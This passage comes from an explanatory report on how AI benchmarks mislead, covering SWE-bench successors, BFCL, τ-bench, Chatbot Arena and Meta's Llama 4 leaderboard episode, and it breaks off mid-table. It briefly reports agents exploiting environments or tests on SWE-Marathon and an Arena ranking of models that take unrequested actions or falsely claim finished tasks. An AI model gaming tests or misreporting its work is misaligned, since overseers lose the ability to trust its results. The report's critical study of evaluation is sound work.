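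The adjustment adds uncertainty that is not included in METR's margins of error. With 47 human solutions, the 95% Wilson interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the raw rate of 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after adjustment. Without adjustment the gap is larger, at 35 points, so maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

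METR found weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference was no longer significant when METR included only the models that had led at their release. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after feedback. The result shows that a Verified score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues without help. However, these models might have produced acceptable code with better instructions, and the result may not hold for the models of 2026.

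Maintainers also reviewed some changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of them. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of difficult items were flawed, because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a good solution, while METR asked whether the rejected solutions were good. A model can fail an unfair test with code that is invalid anyway. The sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval for the share of issues with a valid change runs from about 1% to 18%.

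### What the successors change

SWE-bench Pro is now used much less. Morph, a software vendor, found in September 2026 that neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 had a score on it. Artificial Analysis first replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE, which has 113 items with shorter instructions and much longer solutions. DeepSWE's copies of the projects also leave out their later commit history. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE and Claude Opus 4.7 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro but zero on DeepSWE.

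The change reversed the order of two systems that had themselves stayed the same. In Artificial Analysis' overall coding index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* used DeepSWE only until October and now uses FrontierCode, a set of 132 unpublished tasks from the AI company Cognition. FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would merge the change. Each task has essential checks, which a solution must pass, and others that only assess its quality. A solution that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. An attempt also scores zero if the model looked up the official solution.

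This comes closer to the standard that METR's reviewers applied, but the scores are harder to interpret. An average of 50% could mean that half of the attempts were perfect, or that 71% were acceptable and none had any of the extra qualities. A language model also judges part of the work, so its errors can replace errors in the tests. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, which was also a problem with FrontierMath.

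*SWE-Marathon* (2026) concentrates on length instead. Its 20 tasks took models an average of 27 million tokens per attempt, and the best agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to get around the intended work by exploiting the environment or the tests, despite several layers of checks against this. Long tasks are also expensive to run, which limits how many a benchmark can include. With 20 tasks, the standard error for a score of 30% is about 10 points, so SWE-Marathon can detect a large improvement in models but can't reliably rank the leading ones.

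## The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and τ-bench: tests of tool use

SWE-bench grades an agent's final code but not most of the steps it took to write it. Steps matter more when an agent books flights or buys shares, because a single wrong one can spend someone's money. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model writes correct instructions for software tools. τ-bench, from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, tests whether an agent can use such tools to help a customer while following a business's rules.

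### One function call

A language model produces only text, so it can't check the weather by itself. A developer can give it a description of a weather tool, and the model can then write a function call, which is a structured request to run that tool with stated arguments. The harness runs the tool and passes the result back to the model.

G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the documentation for the Berkeley team's software, describes a tool named `get_current_weather`. It takes a location, which every call must include, and a unit (Celsius or Fahrenheit), which a call may leave out. If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model should write:

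`get_current_weather(location="San Francisco")`

Small mistakes can be costly when a tool does more than look things up. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BFCL in which a user wants to buy 150 shares at the current price. The model should first call a tool that returns the price, $457.23, and then place the order. If it skips the first call, it may invent a price. If it writes 1,500 instead of 150, the user spends ten times as much as intended.

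### Matching a call against the key

Running every call would require working versions of thousands of tools. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by checking how each call is written. The harness parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments. It then compares the function's name, and each argument's name, type and value, with the answer key. The key can list several accepted values for an argument.

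The tree comparison accepts a call that gives the unit before the location, because the order makes no difference, whereas a plain comparison of text would reject it. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports that the method also tolerates differences in formatting but is strict about types, so the number 5 and the text "5" don't match. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) describes how early versions of BFCL also ran both the model's call and the reference call for some items and compared the outputs.

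The basic items come in four kinds. A "simple" item offers one tool and needs one call. A "multiple" item offers several tools, and the model must choose the right one. A "parallel" item needs several calls, as when a user asks about the weather in both San Francisco and Oslo. A "parallel multiple" item offers several tools and needs several calls.

Models can fail the last kind just by writing the wrong number of calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on a different set of artificial training examples. One model wrote the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of the 200 parallel multiple items, compared with 10% and 5.5% for the other two.

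BFCL also tests whether a model declines when no tool fits. In one such item, a user asked about traffic laws in Texas, and a model wrongly called a tool for searching lawsuits. The three fine-tuned models made 17, 11 and 6 such mistakes on 240 items.

A model that never calls a function passes all of these items, so a high score on them means little unless the model also makes calls when it should. They make up 10% of the overall score in the latest version of BFCL.

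### Correct calls that the checker rejects

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) describes a good function call that was marked wrong. A user asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next week. The answer key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and, oddly, "FL" as the location. When the researchers changed the request to say "Miami,FL", models gave the location as "Miami, FL", and the checker rejected it.

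Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded 200 BFCL requests without changing their meaning and tested nine models on them. Every model's score fell, by between 7 and 17.5 percentage points. They attribute most of the drop to the checker, because 70% to 90% of the errors came from mismatched argument values. A model that had memorised the benchmark could show a similar drop in a perturbation test.

Agarwal and colleagues found other reasons BFCL's checker rejects correct calls. It compares lists element by element, even where the order doesn't matter, and treats every argument in the answer key as compulsory. If the weather tool used Fahrenheit by default and the key included that unit, a call that left the unit out would fail, even though it would return the same forecast.

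They wrote a more tolerant checker and ran it and the original on the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat, an OpenAI model. On 2,351 of BFCL's single-turn items, the model scored 84.1% with the original checker and 86.7% with the new one. The new checker accepted 67 calls that the original had rejected, and rejected 6 that the original had accepted. Some of the 67 could be real mistakes, because the new checker accepts longer phrases that another model rates as similar enough. Even so, the total error is small compared with the drop from rewording, probably because BFCL's accepted values were written with the original requests in mind.

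The checker works much worse on other collections. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 function-calling examples from Salesforce, the same model scored 17.4% with BFCL's checker and 82.3% with the tolerant one. Anyone who uses BFCL's checker for a new set of tools therefore needs to test it first.

The main argument for strict matching is that it always gives the same output the same score. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact formats for tool descriptions, calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because the others are subject to the cost and variability of a language-model judge. But strict matching doesn't distinguish harmless mismatches from dangerous ones, so a call with "IL" instead of "Illinois" can lose the same point as one that sells shares instead of buying them.

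### From version 1 to version 4

BFCL has changed a good deal since its launch, as the table shows.

| Version | Date | What it added | What earlier tests lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | February 2024 | Items written by experts, with call matching | A standard test of function calls |
| V2 | August 2024 | Tools and requests contributed by users | Variety, and protection against contamination |
| V3 | September 2024 | Conversations in which calls change a simulated system | Tasks that take several steps |
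| V4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory and changes of format | Information from outside the conversation |

Companies and hobbyists contributed to V2, according to Salesforce, which has worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version. LLM Stats' *BFCL v2* counts 2,251 items and says the aim was to reduce contamination and bias. New items help with contamination only for a while, as with AIME.

V3 was a larger change. In June 2024, the τ-bench paper had objected that BFCL and similar tests gave the model everything it needed in a single message. V3 added conversations in which the model operates simulated systems, such as a file system or a travel agency, whose state carries over from one turn to the next. In some conversations, the user leaves out a necessary detail, and the model should ask for it instead of making it up.

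After each turn, the harness compares the state of the system and the model's responses with a reference. A conversation passes only if every turn passes both checks (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026). If its mistakes were independent, a model that gets each turn right 95% of the time would pass only about 77% of five-turn conversations.

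The reference can be too narrow even when a benchmark checks the state, which should allow for different routes to the same result. *Forethought* (2026) describes a request to book a flight from Los Angeles to New York. The reference solution uses the airport codes LAX and JFK without looking them up. The system under test first looked up the codes and logged in to the booking service, and BFCL marked it wrong. In another case, the system found a support ticket by listing all the user's tickets instead of requesting it by number, and was again marked wrong.

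These examples are convincing, but they don't show how common the problem is. Three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failures, but *Forethought* doesn't report how many verdicts they changed for each system. The annotators may also have helped develop the system whose failures they reviewed.

V4 tests whether a model can combine facts from several web searches, recover from errors and store information for later. It also tests whether changing the prompt's format changes the scores, although this part doesn't count towards the overall score. The web searches use a live commercial service, according to the benchmark's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Search results change over time, so two models tested months apart may not face quite the same task. The software also counts any category a user hasn't run as zero in summary scores, according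 to the same page.

EvalScope lists 5,106 items in BFCL V4, including those from earlier versions. Patil and colleagues concluded in 2025 that leading models were very good at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. Third-party rankings can be misleading when they cover few models. LLM Stats ranks Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, first on V2 with 77.3%, but it compares only five models.

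### τ-bench: a customer, a policy and a database

BFCL fixes the user's messages in advance, whereas in *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a second language model plays the customer and responds to whatever the agent writes. The agent has a policy document, which sets out what it may do, and tools that read or change a database. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

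Mei Davis, a simulated retail customer, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order for cheaper ones, but the shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. Her hidden instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. The right outcome is to return the bottle, which saves $54.04, because the exchange would save only $41.64.

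The harness ignores most of the conversation and scores the result:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case both amounts. The agent can therefore look things up in any order and word its replies freely, without many of the wrong rejections that matching its calls would cause.

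End-state scoring also misses some mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, and still get full marks.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document to test whether the model was following it, the retail score fell by only 4.4 points, but the airline score fell by 22.4. An agent can therefore use common sense to complete most of the retail tasks it solves, while the airline tasks depend heavily on reading the rules. Averaging the two scores hides the fact that they reflect somewhat different abilities.

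### pass^k: how often every attempt succeeds

A programmer who can test ten attempts needs only one that works, which is why coding benchmarks report pass@k. A customer gets one attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

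Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 4. Of the 70 ways to choose 4 of the 8 runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. For the same runs, pass@4 is 1, because only 2 runs failed and any 4 must include a success.

As with pass@k, calculating pass^k directly from the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. Here the estimate would be 0.75⁴, or 0.32. Estimates of pass^k made this way are too high on average.

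GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%, compared with 61% for a single attempt. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others. The actual figure is in between, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others, which an average success rate can't show.

The measure covers only the variation that comes from randomness in what the two models write, because each run starts with the same customer, request and database. Conversations with real customers who had the same problem would vary more.

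### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks have no permitted solution, such as a request to change a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, noticed that an agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set, so this agent scores 38%, ahead of GPT-4o's 35%.

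An agent that does nothing would look even better on reliability, because it behaves the same way every time. Its pass^k is 38% for every k, while GPT-4o's falls as k rises.

Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%. That figure is right for the empty agent but is only an upper limit for others, because an agent that reads the rules and then refuses has earned the point. The airline score is better read like a score on a four-option multiple-choice test, except that the score requiring no ability is 38% instead of 25%. The problem is much smaller in the retail set, where 6% of the tasks have no solution.

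A second flaw is that the check on the agent's messages looks only for certain strings of text. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the expected string comes straight from the database, so an agent that pasted the whole database into its reply would pass. Counting the impossible tasks, which it would also pass, this agent would score about 40% on the airline set without understanding the requests.

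### Wrong references and wayward customers

The answer key for a τ-bench task is a database state, and it is correct only if the customer's instructions lead to a single outcome. If the instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one in each run. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4-Turbo agent and examining those it rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one model may have introduced some bias.

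Some mistakes remained in τ-bench's tasks. Yao and colleagues read through GPT-4o's 40 failures in one run of the retail tasks and traced 4 of them to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Such errors matter more as models get better, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In one task, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer agreed without checking its features. Yao and colleagues accept that the model playing the customer may reason badly, forget things or depart from its instructions, but they argue that real customers are careless too and that agents have to cope with this. This argument holds for the lamp task, but not when the customer asks for something its instructions never mentioned, because the agent then fails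 the task for doing what the customer asked.

### Repairs and new domains

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. In technical support, an agent often can't fix the problem itself and has to guide the customer through the steps. This tests something that the first version couldn't, since only the agent could change anything there.

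τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with more than 75 corrections to existing tasks. According to Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the documentation for the software, these removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed impossible constraints. They also told simulated customers what to do if their first request failed, which leaves them less room to improvise. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the corrections to outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and some to Anthropic, whose own models compete on the benchmark.

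None of these kinds of correction directly addresses the problem of the empty agent. If the right outcome of a task is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing will always pass a check of the database alone. Publishing the empty agent's score next to the others would be a simple remedy.

The new version also has a banking domain, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed payment, for example, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

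The table gives Sierra's results from March 2026 and a later one reported by ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies.

| Domain | System | pass^1 (%) | pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, retail and telecom | Leading models, March 2026 | Over 80 | – |
| Banking | GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5 | 9.3 |
| Banking, with the right documents supplied | Best result, March 2026 | About 40 | – |
| Banking | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 37.4 | 20.6 |

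Supplying the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%. Sierra concludes from this that models had trouble working out what the documents required and carrying it out, as well as finding the information.

Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks across four domains. The three older domains have 278, which leaves 97 for banking. With 97 tasks, a score of 37% has a standard error of about 5 points. The two GPT models attempted the same tasks, which makes the 12-point improvement more convincing than it would be on separate samples. Much stronger models have appeared since May, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably score well above these results.

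### Unfamiliar tools

A good BFCL score carries over to similar test sets. Using their tolerant checker, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-chat scored 86.7% on BFCL's single-turn items and between 82% and 88% on three other large sets. It scored only 53.2% on ConFETTI, a set of conversations from Amazon's cloud division. They had to correct 27% of ConFETTI's entries before using it, so remaining errors may explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that skill with single requests poorly predicts skill in conversation.

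Real systems also offer more tools, many of them similar. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to each of their 200 BFCL items, and all nine models did worse, by 1 to 7.5 points. The smaller drops could be due to chance, but probably not all nine. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, for instance, one model requested the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single team. These models date from 2024, and later ones may be less affected by extra tools.

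Inventing tools during a test ensures that they are new to the model. Megagon's *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use* describes FuncBenchGen, which generates artificial functions that depend on one another's outputs, so that the model must work out which to call first. Success rates fell sharply as the chains of dependent functions grew longer. Models usually wrote valid calls but passed on wrong or outdated values from earlier steps. Repeating the earlier values to the model at each step raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%.

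Call matching on single requests can't detect this weakness, because the model has no earlier values to lose track of. The improvement shows how much a harness can compensate for it. But invented functions are a rather extreme test, because a real tool usually has a name and a purpose that help the model guess how it works.

Familiarity with the test environments may also inflate scores on the standard tests. FunReason-MT, one of the collections that Agarwal and colleagues used, contains 13,530 task records from environments like BFCL's, with file systems and messaging. Sierra's software includes a training interface for τ-bench and separates the tasks into training and test sets. This is useful for research, but a developer who trains an agent on the airline's rules and tools will raise its airline score without necessarily making it better with another company's rules. The banking results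 are consistent with this, since models that scored above 80% on the older domains scored about 25% on the new one. But the banking tasks are also harder, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to unfamiliarity and how much to difficulty.

### Changing interfaces and real customers

The tools in τ-bench are short Python functions that always respond in the same way. Real services go offline or change the arguments they accept. BFCL allows only limited testing of such changes. *Notation Matters* could vary the format of the tool descriptions in multi-turn tasks, but not the format of the calls, because the software that scores the calls accepts only Python.

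Benchmarks that use live services can break when those services change. Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section. The checks still relied on parts of pages that no longer existed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points even though its ability hadn't changed. Simulated tools avoid this problem but leave out the changes that a deployed agent has to handle.

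Sierra has also tested agents that talk with users by voice instead of text. In the three older domains, text agents completed about 85% of tasks when they reasoned before answering and about 54% when they didn't. Voice agents completed between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. The gap between text and voice partly reflects weaker models, but the drop from clean to noisy audio comes from the conditions of the call. In one typical failure, the agent misheard a letter in a confirmation code and could not verify the caller.

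*τ-Voice* attributes 79% to 90% of the failures it examined to the agent. The remaining 10% to 21% had other causes, which could include the simulated caller.

Yao and colleagues did not compare their simulated customers with real ones, so it isn't known how closely an agent's score matches its success rate in a call centre. Even a better simulator would differ from real customers, because scoring a task by its final database state requires the simulated customer to have preferences that lead to exactly one outcome. Real customers often don't know what they want until they hear the options, and some change their minds halfway through.

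## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: what competition for rank does to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena uses real people, unlike τ-bench, whose customers are language models with scripts. Visitors ask whatever they like and vote on the answers, so there is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

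### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence the choice.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes together. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

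P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two models' ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 10-point lead only about 51%.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the first 240,000 votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements. But the votes measure what visitors to one website prefer, on the subjects they choose to ask about. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Leaderboard Illusion* a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

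A high rank on Arena is worth a lot of money. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. In November 2024 OpenAI took first place from Google, which took it back a day later with another version of Gemini. The press also treats the ranking as a judgement of which models are best overall. When Anthropic held the top five places in July 2026, Elmarhar (2026) reported it under the headline *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*.

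### Two versions of Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that, according to Meta's fine print, this version was "optimized for conversationality" and wasn't the one Meta had released.

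Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. With style control, a setting that adjusts the ratings for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

The Decoder warns that score differences between models are often small, so a gap of 30 places can exaggerate the difference in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The experimental version lost only three places under style control, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its advantage. Voters may also have liked its tone or found its answers more helpful.

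Arena said it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets. The Verge noted that the submission hadn't explicitly broken Arena's rules.

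Yann LeCun went further when he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his admission to the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers. But it means Meta's customers couldn't get all the advertised results from one model. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "sidelined the entire Gen AI organization" afterwards, according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*.

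### Testing in private

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta tested on Arena. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could see each variant's score and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

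Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine Cohere variants in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised that a future policy would say explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

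Singh and colleagues tried the method by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and because the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from this chance variation.

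### Picking the best of 27

Suppose that a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The chance that all 27 errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one is. The average of the largest error is therefore

s ∫ x · 27φ(x)Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0s

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. The published score will be about two standard errors too high on average, even though the chosen variant is no better than the rest. The excess is about 0.6 standard errors for the best of 2 variants, 1.5 for the best of 10 and 2.2 for the best of 50.

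If models are evenly matched and there are no ties, the standard error of an Arena rating is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. That is about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 27 variants would gain about 13 points by chance, and the best of 50 about 14. Arena's estimate for 50 variants and 3,000 votes was 11 points.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, although their paper puts them at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, which is inconsistent. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair for gains that come from luck, but real variants also differ in how much voters like them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, a gap of slightly more than two standard errors.

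If Arena rated the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice, the expected excess from luck would be zero. If it keeps the old votes in the average, the excess shrinks gradually. A variant chosen from 27 on the basis of 2,000 votes each starts about 16 points too high and is still about 8 points too high after 2,000 new votes. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it planned to mark the score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. On these assumptions, about half the excess would remain when Arena removed the label.

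Singh and colleagues asked Arena to adopt stricter rules by publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The plans in Arena's reply included neither change.

The excess is also smaller when the variants' errors are correlated. On a fixed benchmark, related models tend to fail the same items, so they share much of their luck. With correlation ρ, the excess for 27 variants is 2.0s√(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) found a typical correlation of 0.71 among related models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which would cut the excess to about 1.1 standard errors. Independence is a better assumption on Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters.

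Even without private tests, luck has probably raised the top score in a crowded ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the joint leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Luck of this size can move a model a few places on Arena, so it can't explain most of the 30-place gap between the two versions of Maverick. Meta's tuning for voters probably mattered far more, and new votes don't correct for that, because new voters are likely to have similar tastes. Arena argued that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". That is reasonable if improvement means pleasing more voters, but a model can please more voters without becoming more capable.

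### Votes as training data

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

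Arena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' lowest figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Old prompts are useful because some of them come up again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much training on Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different proportions of it. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

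| Arena data in training mix | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's Arena rating would rise by as much. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but the two may diverge for models trained on Arena data.

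The flat MMLU scores show that the gain didn't extend to exam questions. It may still have been useful, because practice on real users' requests could well make a model better at answering other people's requests. A test of open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena would measure this better than MMLU does.

Retiring old models also affects Arena's ratings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, although its software listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts while visitors' interests change. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

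### Selective reporting at launch

A company launching a model can choose which benchmark results to publish. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each might lead on about ten, and each developer can publish a table of only the tests its model won. A developer can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as pass@k does, or give its own model a larger reasoning budget than its rivals had. Extra compute raised o3's ARC-AGI-1 score by about 12 points.

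Differences in the harness are harder for readers to spot. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. He calls this gaming, although a developer can have a good reason to use the harness that suits its model best.

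An outside tester's harness can also disadvantage a model. Artificial Analysis at first gave Llama 4 no credit for multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index, while Maverick rose from 49 to 50.

Launch announcements also advertise features that are weak evidence of performance. Meta promoted Scout's ability to take in 10 million tokens at once. On Fiction.live's test of understanding long stories, Scout scored 15.6% at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

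### Who pays whom

Arena became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 episode. That September it began selling detailed analyses of models, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that annualised revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

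Arena therefore ranks companies that are also potential customers, using votes from unpaid users who get free access to the models. It calls itself a neutral third party and has a strong commercial reason to be one, since its analyses would be worth little if nobody trusted its rankings. But it also has a reason to avoid upsetting large developers. None of these reports suggests that a customer can buy a higher rank. The conflict of interest matters more for decisions that outsiders can't easily check, such as how often to show a model or how many private variants to allow.

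In October, Arena expanded into safety with a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

Other evaluators have similar ties. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Scale AI sells training data to developers while helping to run benchmarks that rank their models. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cybersecurity index with partners including IBM and NVIDIA, which also make language models, and some of the index's benchmarks came from partners. A company that supplies test tasks knows more about them than its competitors do, even if it never trains on them.

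Benchmark makers may also have too little reason to spend money on quality. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a benchmark's validity B depends on the investment I and has a value to society of V(B). A private maker receives only a fraction α of that value, so it stops investing when

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

where C′(I) is the cost of a little more investment. Society would benefit from further spending until the same equation held with α = 1. A careful check of the answer key, for example, helps everyone who relies on the scores, but the maker pays for all of it.

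Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, independent governance, secret test items and open procedures. Their conclusion about underinvestment follows almost directly from their assumption that α is below 1, and they don't measure α for any real benchmark. The assumption is plausible for a free public benchmark, but less so for a company like Arena, which can charge for detailed results.

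## What the cases share and where they differ

The problem differs from one benchmark to the next, so spending more on quality would help only if the money went to the right problem. The table lists the main failure in each of ten well-known benchmarks, how it affects scores as a measure of ability, and how people found it.

| Benchmark | Source of items | Scoring | Main failure | Effect on scores | How people found it |
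|---|---|---|---|---|---|
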